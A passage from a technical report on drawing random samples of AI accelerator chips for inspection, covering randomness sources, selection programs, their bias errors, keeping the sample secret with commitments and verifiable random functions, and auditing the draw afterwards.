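A validator can profit from withholding blocks even without a bribe. Alpturer and Weinberg's *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024), cited by Bonneau, calculates how much a validator gains by giving up some blocks to be picked more often later. A validator with 20% of all deposits can get 20.68% of the blocks instead of 20% by using the best strategy. This small gain gives a large validator a reason to withhold blocks even when no chip draw is at stake, so a missing block before a draw would not prove that someone tried to manipulate the draw. Ferreira and colleagues likewise warn that penalties do not always outweigh what a validator can gain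 by manipulation.

A delay function would help here too. Raikwar and Gligoroski describe a proposal by Justin Drake to feed the RANDAO value into one, but note that the proposal has no formal security analysis.

### The sources side by side

A facility without a network can still use any of the public numbers if somebody brings them in on paper. Both sides can check them later against the published record.

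| Source | Who can bias it | Who can predict it | Who can check it | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, with each side throwing its own | Only somebody who controls both sides' dice, or one side's after seeing the other's | Only somebody who controls both sides' dice | People in the room; others rely on witnesses and film | 40 dice, two boxes, paper, offline laptops |
| Lottery machine | Whoever loads or runs it | The same people, if they rig it | People who watch; others rely on witnesses and film | The machine and its staff |
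| Trading volumes | Anyone who trades last; exchange staff | Exchange staff, shortly before publication | Anyone, from the named official figures | Access to the figures |
| Closing prices | Large traders; exchange staff | Exchange staff, shortly before publication | Anyone, from the named official figures | Access to the figures |
| Bitcoin block hash | The miner that finds the block, by giving up the reward | That miner, just before publishing | Anyone with a copy of the blockchain | A network connection |
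| Ethereum's RANDAO | The last proposers before the draw, by giving up their rewards | The last proposers, seconds to minutes ahead | Anyone with a copy of the blockchain | A network connection |

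## Turning the random number into a list of chips

Once both sides have the seed, a fixed program turns it into 60 serial numbers. The program can either compute row numbers from the seed or give every chip a random rank and select the 60 with the lowest ranks. Either method takes only a few lines of code, but programs this short have failed in real draws.

### The index method and the rank method

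The *index method* expands the seed into a series of large numbers and reduces each to a row of the chip list. This version uses the expansion that Kelsey and colleagues recommend:

```
V = SHA-256(0x00, seed)
i = 0
repeat until the sample has 100 rows:
    i = i + 1
    Y = SHA-256(0x01, V, i written as 8 bytes)
    row = (Y mod 100,000) + 1
    if the row is not in the sample yet, add it
```

"Mod" means the remainder after division, so Y mod 100,000 is a number from 0 to 99,999. The commas mean that the program joins the pieces into one string before hashing. It continues to 100 rows because the committing statement asks for 60 chips and 40 reserves. (The IETF's committee draw avoids repeats in another way. It strikes each chosen name off the list and divides the next number by a divisor that is one smaller.)

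The *rank method* hashes the seed together with each chip's serial number:

```
for every chip on the list:
    rank = SHA-256(seed, serial number)
sort the chips by rank, lowest first
the first 60 are the sample, the next 40 the reserves
```

In *Consistent Sampling with Replacement*, Rivest (2018) calls these ranks "ticket numbers" and traces the idea to a method for finding similar web pages. A typical laptop computes about a million SHA-256 hashes a second, so ranking 100,000 chips takes about a tenth of a second. Bonneau suggests the same method for public lotteries.

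### Drawing three chips from ten

The ranks in this table are made up. Real ones have up to 78 digits.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Rank | 52 | 7 | 88 | 31 | 64 | 19 | 93 | 45 | 76 | 28 |

The rank method picks B, F and J, with D as the first reserve. For the index method, say the expanded numbers are 473, 348 and 620 (also made up). Dividing each by 10 leaves remainders of 3, 8 and 0. Adding 1 gives rows 4, 9 and 1, which are chips D, I and A.

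Now suppose someone discovers that the operator sold chip B in January and deletes it from the list. Under the rank method, the other nine chips keep their order, so the sample becomes F, J and D. Under the index method, the program divides by 9 instead of 10. The remainders are 5, 6 and 8, which correspond to G, H and J on the shortened list. All three chips in the index method's sample have changed, even though B was never one of them.

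If inspectors skip bad entries and leave the list unchanged, both methods work equally well. The rank method is safer if someone changes the list anyway, or if the two sides have lists that differ by a few entries, because the resulting samples differ by a few chips at most. This holds only if the seed stays the same, so nobody should recompute H, the hash of the committing statement, from a corrected list.

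The rank method also lets people check one chip without seeing the rest of the list. A company that rents a single accelerator can hash the chip's serial number with the seed and compare the result with the rank of the 60th chip. A chip that appears in two rows gets the same rank both times, so the duplicate does not raise its chance of being selected.

The rank method's weakness is that a chip's rank depends on the exact text of its serial number. If the operator could "correct" a typing error in a drawn chip's number after the seed became public, the chip would get a new rank and almost certainly leave the sample. Outsiders also can't rank serial numbers that the operator has sealed, but they can always compute row numbers. The rank method therefore looks better for an open list and the index method for a sealed one.

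### Errors that bias the sample

If a program picks from a list of 100,000 rows by dividing a 17-bit random number by 100,000 and taking the remainder, the first 31,072 rows are twice as likely to be picked as the rest. A 17-bit number has 2^17, or 131,072, possible values, which is enough to number every row. The values from 0 to 99,999 pick each row once, and the other 31,072 pick the first 31,072 rows again. An operator that knows this can list its 4,000 misused chips last, which raises its chance of escaping detection from 8.6% to about 16%.

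Larger random numbers make the bias negligible. With 32 bits, the favored rows are only about one part in 43,000 more likely to be chosen. Kelsey and colleagues allow the remainder method with 512 bits for lists of up to 2^384 entries, which keeps the bias below 2^−128, or about one in 3 × 10^38. By their general rule, the 256 bits of a SHA-256 hash give the same guarantee for lists of up to 2^128 entries.

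*Random problems with R* (Ottoboni and Stark, 2018) recommends a method without this bias. The program takes just enough random bits to number every entry on the list, here 17, and discards any number that is too large, which for this list would be about 24% of them. The paper criticizes R, a programming language popular with statisticians, for multiplying a random fraction by the length of the list and rounding down. With R's method, some entries on a list of a million could be up to 1.0004 times as likely to be chosen as others, and on a list of two billion the ratio approached 2.

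If the program doesn't skip repeats, it will name some chip twice in about 1.8% of draws, because sixty picks form 1,770 pairs and each pair has a one in 100,000 chance of matching. Opening 59 chips instead of 60 raises the operator's chance of escape only slightly, to 9.0%. But after both sides have seen the sample, they could argue about whether to add another chip, and which one.

Asking an AI model to choose the rows is also a bad idea. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models favored certain numbers even when they wrote and ran Python code to do the sampling, possibly because the tool running the code set its own seed. Gemini 3 Pro became fairly reliable when told to use the current time as the seed, but in an inspection that would allow grinding, where someone tries different times until one produces a sample they like.

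### Errors that give two samples from one seed

Some mistakes leave the draw fair but produce different chips on different computers. An agreement that specifies only "use Python with seed 12345" can cause this. *Randompack* (Jónasson, 2026) lists the default random number generators of 26 languages and libraries, including different ones for Python's random module, the NumPy library for Python and the language Julia.

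Even the same language can change between versions. The R Project (2019) replaced the method that Ottoboni and Stark had criticized, so the same seed can now select different entries unless the user asks for the old method. A Python developer explained on the language's bug tracker that random() is meant to stay stable, but that randrange(), which picks whole numbers, may change and has done so once. Under NumPy's *Compatibility policy*, users can count on identical numbers only from the same build, in the same environment and on the same machine, partly because processors differ in how they calculate with decimals. The two short programs above avoid these problems because they use only SHA-256 and whole numbers.

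The two sides still need exact rules about text, because a hash function works on bytes. "0417" and "417" have unrelated hashes, and so do "ab12" and "AB12". A file saved on Windows may have an extra invisible character at the end of every line. The seed could be entered as 32 raw bytes or 64 typed characters, and the two forms give different samples. Sorting can differ too, since some programs put row 10 before row 9. Including the row numbers in the file prevents that.

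Eastlake's proposed update to the IETF method shows how easily such rules go wrong. It forbids Unicode text because the same word can have several encodings. It also requires every whole number to end with a period, so 7.0 becomes "7.", but its table of examples shows 42 as "42" without a period. Two careful programmers could select different people if one followed the rule and the other followed the table. Eastlake made the published example code the authority on any ambiguity.

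### Giving some chips a higher chance

The parties may agree that some chips deserve more attention than others. The simplest way to give them more is to set a quota of chips to inspect from each group, such as each operator. With the rank method, the program sorts the chips once and takes each operator's lowest-ranked chips until that operator's quota is full.

Equal quotas can make misuse by a large operator harder to detect. Suppose three operators hold 70,000, 20,000 and 10,000 of the 100,000 chips, and the inspector opens 20 from each. If the largest operator misused 4,000 chips, the inspector has a 31% chance of missing all of them. Proportional quotas of 42, 12 and 6 would bring that back down to about 8.5%.

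Alternatively, each chip can carry a weight, *w*. If newer accelerators get a weight of 3 and older ones a weight of 1, the program computes

u = (rank + 1) / 2^256

key = −ln(u) / w

and takes the 60 chips with the lowest keys. (Ln is the natural logarithm, and u is a number between 0 and 1.) Dividing by 3 pulls a newer chip toward the front, so it comes ahead of any given older chip three times in four. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, writes the same method as u^(1/w) and takes the largest values. It also has uses far from inspections. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies it to choose which posts on an online platform to check.

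At each pick, a chip's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of the chips not yet picked. Its overall chance of being in the sample is not exactly proportional to its weight. Many users don't realize this, according to notstatschat's *Another way to not sample without replacement* (2024). Efraimidis gives the example of two picks from four items with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. The heavy item gets into the sample 70% of the time, but exact proportionality would require 80%. For 60 chips out of 100,000, the discrepancy is below 0.1%.

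Logarithms reintroduce decimals, which computers have to round. *Weighted Sampling Without Replacement from Data Streams* (2015) notes that methods of this kind lose some accuracy to rounding. Two computers that round differently could in principle disagree about the 60th chip, though this is very unlikely because it would require two nearly identical keys. Using whole-number weights avoids the problem. The program computes three ranks for a newer chip, hash(seed, serial number, 1) and the same with 2 and 3, and keeps the lowest. This gives exactly the same odds as the formula.

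The US Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) applies a similar scheme to skilled-worker visas. According to Bloomberg Government's *H-1B Visa Weighted Selection Regulation Released by DHS*, workers at the highest of four wage levels enter the pool four times, and those at the next level three times.

If 20,000 of the 100,000 chips are new, giving them a weight of 3 raises the number expected in the sample from 12 to about 26. An operator that misused 4,000 new chips then has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, while one that misused 4,000 old chips has an 18% chance. Such weights make sense only if a forbidden run needs the newer chips. The inspector must also account for the weights in any estimate, because a misused new chip in the sample represents about 780 chips on the list and an old one about 2,330.

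**The parties must fix the weights, and which weight each chip gets, before the seed exists.** Once the seed exists, everybody can compute every chip's key. The operator could then try to have a drawn chip reclassified from new to old, for example by arguing that "new" means made since 2026 rather than since 2025. If that worked, the chip's key would triple, and the chip would have about a two-in-three chance of dropping out of the sample.

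### The annulled US visa lottery of 2012

Each year the United States gives 50,000 diversity visas to people from countries that have sent few immigrants. For the 2012 lottery, nearly 15 million petitions arrived in October and early November 2010, and about 100,000 people would win the right to apply. The rules required a computer to number the petitions within each region, put each region's numbers in random order, and select from the top until the region's quota was full.

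The State Department posted the results on 1 May 2011. People soon complained that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days of the 30-day period. The department closed the website on 5 May, after about 22,000 winners had seen their results, and annulled the lottery on 13 May. The federal appeals court ruling in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Cir. 2012) puts the final share of winning petitions from those two days at 98%.

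This happened because the program that was supposed to randomize the order instead picked petitions in the order they were stored on the hard drives, which was nearly the order of arrival. The other 2% of winners came from later in the month because the database had filled small gaps on the drives with later petitions.

The department had used a commercial statistics package successfully for years. In November 2010 its technology office decided to replace it with a new program from a contractor, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011). The tests checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. Nobody tested whether the order was random, and the office's independent testing team took no part. A chip program with the same flaw would select rows 1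 to 60 and pass any test that checks only for 60 different, valid rows.

A group of the first winners sued to keep their places. The courts sided with the department because the first lottery was not run according to its rules. Most of those who sued did not win the second lottery.

If a chip program has an error like this, the parties should keep the seed and run a corrected program on it, because a new seed would amount to a redraw. To allow for this, the committing statement can include the method in plain pseudocode. As in Eastlake's update, the program can settle anything the written method leaves open, but if the program plainly contradicts the written method, the parties should follow the written method. The written method gives only one sample for each seed, so neither side can use the correction to get a sample it prefers.

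### Comparing two programs on test seeds

Most such errors should come out before the draw if each side writes its own program from the same written method, preferably in a different language and without seeing the other's code. The parties then run both programs on seeds that they have agreed for testing only:

1. They check the hash function on a published value. The SHA-256 hash of the three letters "abc", for instance, begins with ba7816bf.
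2. They hash the texts "test 1" to "test 1000" to get 1,000 test seeds, run both programs on the real chip list, and compare all 100 rows of every draw in order.
3. If any row differs, they compare the intermediate values to find the first step at which the programs disagree.
4. They add awkward cases, such as a seed that begins with zeros or a list with a single chip.

Eastlake published a model for the third step in the original IETF method. This worked example draws 16 names from a list of 25 and shows every hash, divisor and selected entry.

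The number of test seeds matters because some rules rarely apply. Only about 5% of 100-row draws contain a repeat, so ten seeds would probably never trigger the rule for skipping repeats, while a thousand would trigger it about 48 times.

Two programs can also agree and both be wrong if the written method contains the error. The parties should therefore count how many of the 100,000 selections from the thousand test draws fall in each block of 10,000 rows on the list. Each count should be about 10,000, give or take 200. The 17-bit mistake would raise the first block's count to about 15,300, and the visa lottery's mistake would put every selection in that block.

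The tests have to end before the parties publish H, because the committing statement includes the hash of the program. Attaching the test seeds and their results lets outsiders check their own programs against them. On the day of the draw, both sides run their programs on the real seed and compare the samples again, which would catch a program written to produce correct samples from the test seeds but a rigged one from the real seed.

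## Keeping the selection secret until inspectors have access

When both sides run the selection program on a public seed, the operator learns the 60 serial numbers at the same moment as the inspector, and could tamper with those chips before they are examined. If the pulse appears at noon on 15 March and inspectors arrive on the morning of the 18th, the operator has almost three days alone with the selected chips. Such early notice does no harm in a draw for a committee, because the people chosen can't do much about the result.

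### What three days' warning is worth

With a warning, the operator can put its best technicians on the few misused chips in the sample, which number six or fewer in 99% of draws. Shavit notes that somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its built-in security, though most such attacks leave damage that an inspector would see. Hiding the damage on 4,000 chips is probably hopeless, but an operator might manage six. It might also have run its chips without the required logging software, and install it only on the 60 that inspectors will open. (Shavit's remedy is to have chips report remotely, well before any inspection, that they have the current version.)

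If the operator can deal with every misused chip in the sample, the leak raises its chance of escaping detection from 8.6% to nearly 100%. If one in ten of these attempts fails, each of the 60 picks has a 0.4% chance of exposing the misuse, and the operator escapes 79% of the time. If it learns only 30 of the 60 serial numbers but deals with every misused chip among them, it escapes 29% of the time.

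### Three timelines

The two sides can wait until inspectors are on site to draw the sample. Alternatively, the inspector can use a sealed random number or a private key to learn the sample earlier and keep it secret.

| | Draw on site | Inspector's sealed secret | Inspector's private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nothing | The inspector publishes a commitment to a secret, s | Nothing (the inspector registered its public key in January) |
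| 8 March | The operator closes the chip list, and both sides publish H | The same | The same |
| 15 March, 12:00 | Nothing | The pulse appears, and the inspector privately computes the sample | The pulse appears, and the inspector privately computes the seed, a proof and the sample |
| 18 March, 9:00 | Inspectors arrive, and the operator stops moving chips and changing records | The same | The same |
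| 10:00 | Both sides throw dice and compute the sample | The inspector opens s, and both sides compute the sample | The inspector shows the seed and the proof, and both sides compute the sample |
| 10:15 | Inspectors open the first chip | The same | The same |

The operator can file a list every month, whether or not an inspection is planned, much as nuclear plants file daily mailbox declarations. If it finalized lists only before inspections, the timing would reveal that one was coming.

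### Drawing after a freeze

Drawing the sample on site prevents advance leaks, because nobody knows the sample until the operator can no longer act on it. This works only if the freeze is enforced, so that no server leaves its rack and nobody opens a casing or installs new software on a chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centers. Such cameras could also cover the hour between the inspectors' arrival at the gate and the draw.

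Usage records are harder to freeze because the operator may be able to edit them remotely. Before anyone throws the dice, the operator could publish a Merkle root, a single hash computed from all its records. Any record it changed afterward would no longer match the root.

The freeze is a nuisance for an honest operator. Accelerators break down, and technicians may need to replace some of them during a three-day inspection. The rules could allow this if an inspector watches and the old chip goes into a sealed box until the inspection is over. An on-site draw also gives inspectors no time to prepare. If the 100,000 chips are spread over several cities, the team doesn't know where to send people until the draw, and every site has to stay frozen while they travel.

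### A secret that the inspector opens at the door

To learn the sample before traveling, the inspector picks a random 256-bit number, s, and publishes hash(draw number, s). Once the pulse is out, the inspector can compute

seed = hash(s, pulse, H).

The operator can't work out which chips are selected without s, the inspector's secret value. The inspector can't steer the result either, because it had to choose s before anyone knew the pulse. On arrival, the inspector reveals s, and the operator checks it against the commitment.

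The number has to come from the inspector's own generator or dice. NIST warns users of its beacon never to use the published values as secret keys, because they are public.

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes the same idea for airport searches. Before the checkpoint opens, the security agency commits to a secret number R. Officials then roll dice in public to get a number S, and R + S becomes the key for the day. When a traveler gives a name, the agency combines it with the key and announces whether to search that person. Travelers can't predict whether they'll be searched because they don't know R. In the evening the agency reveals R, and travelers can check that the agency followed the rule.

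### Numbered commitments

A commitment binds the inspector only if it is the only one. Suppose the inspector sends 50 commitments to 50 different notaries, waits for the pulse, and opens whichever one gives the sample it wants. It would have a 95% chance of getting a chip from a competitor's most valuable cluster of 100. A bribed inspector who knows which chips the operator misused would need only 20 commitments for an 84% chance of a clean sample. Outsiders would see only the commitment that was opened, and it would open correctly.

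The remedy is a public register, signed by both sides, with one numbered commitment for each draw. A commitment that isn't in the register doesn't count, and the inspector must eventually open every commitment in it.

Inspectors also have to open the secrets for canceled visits. Suppose the register has 12 commitments, one for each month, but inspectors make only four visits a year and choose the months themselves. They could look at each month's sample in private and visit only when it included chips they wanted to examine. The chance that at least one of the 12 samples includes a chip from the valuable cluster is 51%. Opening all 12 secrets would let outsiders check whether inspectors had chosen suspiciously convenient samples, but four visits are not much evidence. It seems better to let the seed determine when visits happen. Inspectors could visit only in months when the seed is divisible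 by three, which gives four visits a year on average and still prevents the operator from predicting them. They could open the secrets for skipped months soon afterwards to prove that those months' seeds were not divisible by three.

An inspector could also cite bad weather to call off a trip after seeing a sample they disliked. As with a late opening in commit-reveal, a canceled visit should only postpone the sample's inspection.

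Using a fresh secret for each draw prevents one opening from exposing later draws, but the inspector could choose new secrets to suit itself unless something prevents it. *A Practical and Provable Technique to Make Randomized Systems Accountable* describes the same dilemma for computers that check each other's behavior. If a machine reveals the seed of its random number generator, others can predict its future choices, but letting it pick a new seed after each check allows a dishonest machine to pick seeds strategically. Registering commitments to the secrets in advance solves this problem for a limited number of draws.

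### Verifiable random functions

With a *verifiable random function* (VRF), the inspector can register one key and use it for any number of draws. A VRF works like a hash function with a private key. Only the key holder can compute the output, but anyone can use the public key to check the key holder's proof that the output is correct. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) introduced the idea because the owner of an ordinary keyed function could report a false output without anyone noticing. Publishing the key would expose the false output, but it would also reveal every future output.

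Their definition has three parts:

- *Provability.* For every input, the key holder can prove the correct output.
- *Uniqueness.* Nobody can prove two different outputs for the same input and public key, even if somebody chose the key dishonestly.
- *Pseudorandomness.* Somebody without the private key may ask for outputs and proofs on any inputs they like. They then name a new input and receive either its true output or a random string, with equal chances. If they may use at most s steps of computing, they guess which one it is with probability at most ½ + 1/s.

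For the chips, the input is H and the pulse, and the output is the seed. Because the output is pseudorandom, the operator can't predict the sample. The inspector can't steer it either, because each pulse gives exactly one seed that the inspector can prove valid. An ordinary digital signature would not be enough, because many signature schemes mix in fresh random numbers and so allow many valid signatures for one message. With such a scheme, the inspector could sign the pulse about 17 times and use the signature that selected a chip from the valuable cluster.

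*Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, 2022) specifies a version based on RSA, and a small example shows why its proof is unique. Suppose the public key is n = 55 with exponent 3, and the pulse and H hash to 12. The proof is the number below 55 whose cube leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 55. Only 23 works, since 23³ = 12,167 = 221 × 55 + 12. For a full-size n, finding the proof requires the private key, but anyone who is given the proof can check it by cubing it. The seed is the hash of the proof, so the inspector has to keep the proof secret until the inspector reaches the door.

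A dishonest inspector might register a defective key. With n = 91, nine numbers, including 2 and 15, leave a remainder of 8 when cubed and divided by 91, so the inspector could choose among nine seeds. (With a full-size key of this kind, only about one pulse in nine would have any valid proof, so the inspector would also have to fake many technical faults.) Goldberg and colleagues therefore forbid the RSA version wherever an adversary might create the key.

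The elliptic-curve version of a verifiable random function allows only one provable output for each input, whatever the key. The private key is a number x, and the public key is x times a fixed point on the curve. The key holder turns the input into another point, P, computes x times P, and proves that this x is the one used in the public key, without revealing it. Only one x matches the public key, so x times P can have only one value, and the seed is the hash of that value. Rival states should use this version with its optional check of the public key switched on, which keeps outputs unpredictable even if somebody chose the key maliciously.

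### Algorand's secret committees

The blockchain Algorand uses VRFs to pick the small committees that vote on each block. An attacker who knew the members in advance could bribe them or knock them offline. In the design that Gilad, Hemo and colleagues describe in *Algorand*, each user applies a VRF to a public seed with their private key and learns from the output whether they are on the committee. Users who hold more of the currency are more likely to be chosen. Members publish the proof along with their vote. They vote only once, so an attacker who then learns their names is too late to interfere. In tests on 1,000 rented computers simulating up to 500,000 users, the system confirmed transactions in under a minute. *Homomorphic Sortition* (2022) credits Algorand with the first use of a secret election to protect a blockchain's leaders, and *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) describes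 the committees similarly.

In Algorand, the people drawn are the first to know. An inspection has to reverse this so that the operator of a drawn chip is the last to know, which means the inspector has to hold the key, not the operator or the chips.

The reversal also makes it easier to deal with a selected party that stays silent. Christ, Choi and colleagues point out in *Accountable Secret Leader Election* that if the winner of a secret election does nothing, nobody can tell who won, and winners can exploit this to slow or bias the system. In a chip draw, everybody knows that the inspector must provide a proof.

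### Leaks and stolen keys

None of this cryptography stops an inspector from telling the operator which chips were selected. With a sealed secret or a private key, the inspector learns at noon on 15 March which 60 chips were drawn, and a bribed employee could phone the operator with the list. Every later check would still succeed, because the draw itself was done correctly.

Maintenance logs may reveal a leak. Suppose technicians normally touch one chip in a thousand over three days. If nothing had leaked, the logs or cameras would show them touching two of the 60 chips between the pulse and the freeze in only about 0.2% of draws. The operator could hide the pattern by servicing thousands of other chips, but the sudden increase in work would also look odd.

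The simplest protection is to name a later pulse. If the pulse comes at 8:00 on the morning of the visit, a leak gives the operator one hour. The inspecting side can also split the secret, so that headquarters holds s₁, the team leader holds s₂, and the seed depends on both. Neither can work out the sample alone, and they combine the two numbers only when the team arrives at the site. But this also prevents the inspectors from preparing for the sample in advance, and an on-site draw gives the same protection with less to guard.

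Theft does more damage to a VRF than to sealed secrets. A thief who copies s learns one sample, while one who copies the private key learns every later sample until the inspector replaces the key. A careful thief leaves no sign of the theft, so the inspector may not know to replace it. Bonneau lists this lack of "forward security" as a weakness of randomness beacons that use a VRF. The inspector can limit the damage by keeping the key on an offline device and replacing it on fixed dates, such as every January. It must not register several keys at once, because that would bring back the problem of multiple commitments. Sealed secrets lose their advantage if the inspector keeps all 12 on the same laptop, where a thief could copy them together.

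Sealed secrets look like the better choice for a few planned draws a year. A VRF is more useful when inspectors need many draws or cannot say in advance how many.

### Beacon operators allied with one side

A beacon insider can leak the pulse to the operator early, but the operator's chance of escape stays at 8.6% unless it also steals the inspector's secret (s or the private key). If it had both before 8 March, it could fit its chip list to the seed.

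A beacon insider who helps the inspector is more dangerous than one who helps the operator, because the inspector can share its secret, s. If the beacon's staff can choose the pulse, they can try different values until the sample includes a chip from the valuable cluster. The operator can prevent this by committing to a number, y, before the pulse and revealing it just afterwards. The seed becomes hash(s, y, pulse, H), so the insider has to choose the pulse without knowing y. The operator gains nothing by refusing to reveal y, because without s it can't tell whether the sample is good or bad for it. Mixing a rival beacon's pulse into the seed would also work.

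At some beacons, such as drand, insiders can predict the output but not change it. An inspector who learned the pulse from them could try different values of s until one gave the desired sample. In the timeline above, the inspector must commit to s on 1 March, a week before H exists. The inspector could still try to reword the committing statement, so the operator should add its own random number as the last line. Gilad and colleagues have a similar rule for Algorand, where users must choose their keys well before the seed that decides the committees.

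An on-site draw with dice avoids the whole problem because it uses no beacon.

### Naming the site, the hall and the chips in stages

The inspector can also reveal the sample in stages. The operator learns the site only when it has to arrange access, the hall when it has to unlock a door, and the chip when an inspector is at the rack.

Random selection at each stage can badly weaken the sample, though. Suppose the 100,000 chips fill four equal halls, and the operator keeps all 4,000 misused ones in one hall. If the draw picks one hall and takes all 60 chips from it, the operator escapes detection 75% of the time, because inspectors usually go to the wrong hall. If the draw takes 15 chips from each hall, the operator escapes about 7% of the time. When inspectors can reach every hall, the hall draw should therefore decide only the order of their visits, and the freeze has to cover all four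 halls until they finish the last one.

When the halls are in different countries, visiting one at a time may be the only practical option. This takes time. After 12 monthly draws, the chance that inspectors have never visited the hall with the violation is about 3%, but a late visit can find the violation only if the evidence is still there.

Within a hall, it helps to name the chips one at a time. At Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips a year, an inspector opens about four per working day, so a team of five needs three days for 60. If the inspector names all 60 on the first morning, the last ones wait until the third day with only the freeze to protect them.

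A single seed doesn't allow this, because whoever has it can compute all 60 rows. The inspector needs a separate secret for each chip. With a VRF, it adds a counter to the input:

row i = VRF(private key; H, pulse, i) mod 100,000 + 1.

Each row has its own proof, and by the pseudorandomness property the first 12 proofs reveal nothing about row 13. With sealed secrets, the inspector can commit to 100 numbers through a Merkle root and open them one by one. If the two sides use dice, they throw again for each chip. To select 15 chips from each hall, the program draws 15 from that hall's part of the list.

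The inspector has to go through the numbers in order and examine all 60 chips. Otherwise it could skip a chip it had agreed to spare, or stop after 40 to protect a friend from what the next chip would show. If a number picks a row that has already been picked, the next number is used instead. Any reserves come from the numbers after those used to pick the 60.

### When the operator may know the sample

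Secrecy matters much less for records that the operator sealed before the draw. Under Cankaya's design, the inspecting side already holds the hashes of the network traffic, so it can publicly announce which ones it will check. In Shavit's design, a chip can sign the hash of each memory copy and send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The chip must wait for the server to confirm receipt before resuming work, so the operator can no longer alter the hash by the time of the draw.

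This relies on the devices having captured all the traffic accurately. An unrecorded cable would let traffic bypass the taps. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch, and random inspections of other critical parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) uses passive splitters in the optical fibers to copy the traffic, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The draw must also have been unpredictable while the chips were working.

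Inspectors still need surprise for the physical examination. It would be sensible to draw the sealed records publicly and the chips secretly or on site. If an operator had tampered with the logging on its misused chips, all the sealed records might still appear correct when opened. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the tampering on a chip that the operator had no time to repair.

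## Checking the draw afterwards and dealing with missing chips

Once inspectors have the chips, the two sides no longer need secrecy and can publish how the draw was done. Outsiders can then check that the procedure selects these 60 chips and that inspectors examined all of them. The first check is a calculation that takes a few minutes on a laptop. The second is harder because chips sometimes break down or get moved, and an operator can give the same reasons for withholding a misused chip.

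### The file that must survive

Suppose the seed combined H (the hash of the committing statement), a random value from each side, and the noon pulse of 15 March. To repeat the draw years later, an outsider needs:

- the committing statement, with the chip list or, if the operator sealed the list, its Merkle root
- H, with dated receipts from the outsiders who received it on 8 March
- both sides' commitments, and the secrets and values that opened them
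- the pulse, its signature, and the certificate for the beacon's public key
- the selection program and the written method behind it
- the program's output, all 100 rows in order
- a log of when each message arrived, when the freeze began and when inspectors reached each chip
- the inspection report

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) offers a model for the inspection report in its description of how US officials or accredited auditors could check that exported AI chips are still where they should be. The inspection report would list the serial numbers verified, any discrepancies, explanations and recommended follow-up. Inspectors would also file photographs stamped with the time and place.

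The certificate is easy to forget. Kelsey and colleagues recommend that certificates expire within five years. A beacon must supply old certificates on request, but it may have closed by the time someone asks, so archives in several countries should hold complete copies of the file.

### Repeating the draw

The outsider goes through the file in this order:

1. Hash the committing statement and compare the result with H on the dated receipts. Then hash the list and the program, and compare those results with the hashes in the statement.
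2. Check that the list has 100,000 rows and no duplicates.
3. Hash each opened value with its secret, compare the result with the commitment, and check that both commitments arrived before the deadline.
4. Get the pulse from an archive, and check its timestamp, its signature and its links to other pulses.
5. Compute the seed with the formula in the statement.
6. Run the program, or preferably another program written from the same method, and compare all 100 rows.
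7. Compare the rows with the inspection report. Inspectors should have opened the first 60 chips and taken any reserves in order.

At step 4, a checker who doesn't read the timestamp inside the pulse could mistake the 12:01 pulse for the noon one. In the format that Kelsey and colleagues specify, if the beacon skipped noon, a request for the noon pulse returns the next available pulse, not an error message. The fallback rule may allow the 12:01 pulse, but the file should then prove that the beacon skipped noon. The 12:01 pulse provides that proof because it links directly back to the 11:59 pulse.

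One mismatch usually makes every later number wrong too, so the outsider should report the first step that failed. The cause may be harmless, such as a lost leading zero, and checking another copy of the file will often resolve the mismatch.

### What witnesses have to confirm

The calculation proves that the list, seed and program lead to these 60 chips, that each side opened the value it had committed to, and that somebody with the beacon's key signed the pulse. It cannot prove that the dice landed as recorded on the signed sheet, that the operator's value arrived at 11:19 rather than 11:21, or that nobody read the pulse early. Checking those facts requires film, receipts and witnesses, like the observers who became suspicious of the rigged Ohio recount.

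The records can partly prove when a document was finished. If a document quotes a pulse and outsiders hold its hash, it was finished after the pulse was published and before they received the hash. For example, if an inspector's report quotes the 10:00 pulse and three outsiders have its hash by 10:30, the inspector finished the report in that half hour. This relies on the outsiders' clocks, which is a reason to use several outsiders. It would help to mark each entry in the file as calculated or witnessed, and to name the witnesses.

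### Checking a secret list

Anyone can check a public file, including rival governments, universities, journalists and companies that rent the chips. If the chip list is classified or commercially secret, only a small group can check everything, but most of the checking can still be public. With the index method, the public can check everything except which chip is in each row.

The group could have two members from each side and a fifth whom both accept. At the operator's site, they would examine the opened entries and their Merkle paths, or the whole list if the operator built no tree. Each member would then sign a public statement that gives H and says whether the entries match it. Every member needs the right to publish "no match" without the others' consent, or a majority could hide a mismatch. A third country still has to trust that at least one of the five would report it.

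IAEA safeguards agreements divide information in a similar way. The agency may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it for their work, but may publish only summaries.

### How a few excuses defeat the sample

Suppose the draw selects a misused chip and the operator reports that it burned out last week. If the rules drop such chips from the sample, the operator avoids detection whenever it can excuse every misused chip selected.

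| Chips the operator may excuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape | 8.6% | 30% | 57% | 78% |

A 5% allowance for breakdowns would let the operator excuse three chips in a sample of 60 without penalty. The average sample contains only 2.4 misused chips, so **three such excuses raise the operator's chance of escaping detection from about 9% to about 78%**. Replacing the excused chips with reserves lowers this only to 76%, because most of the reserves are clean.

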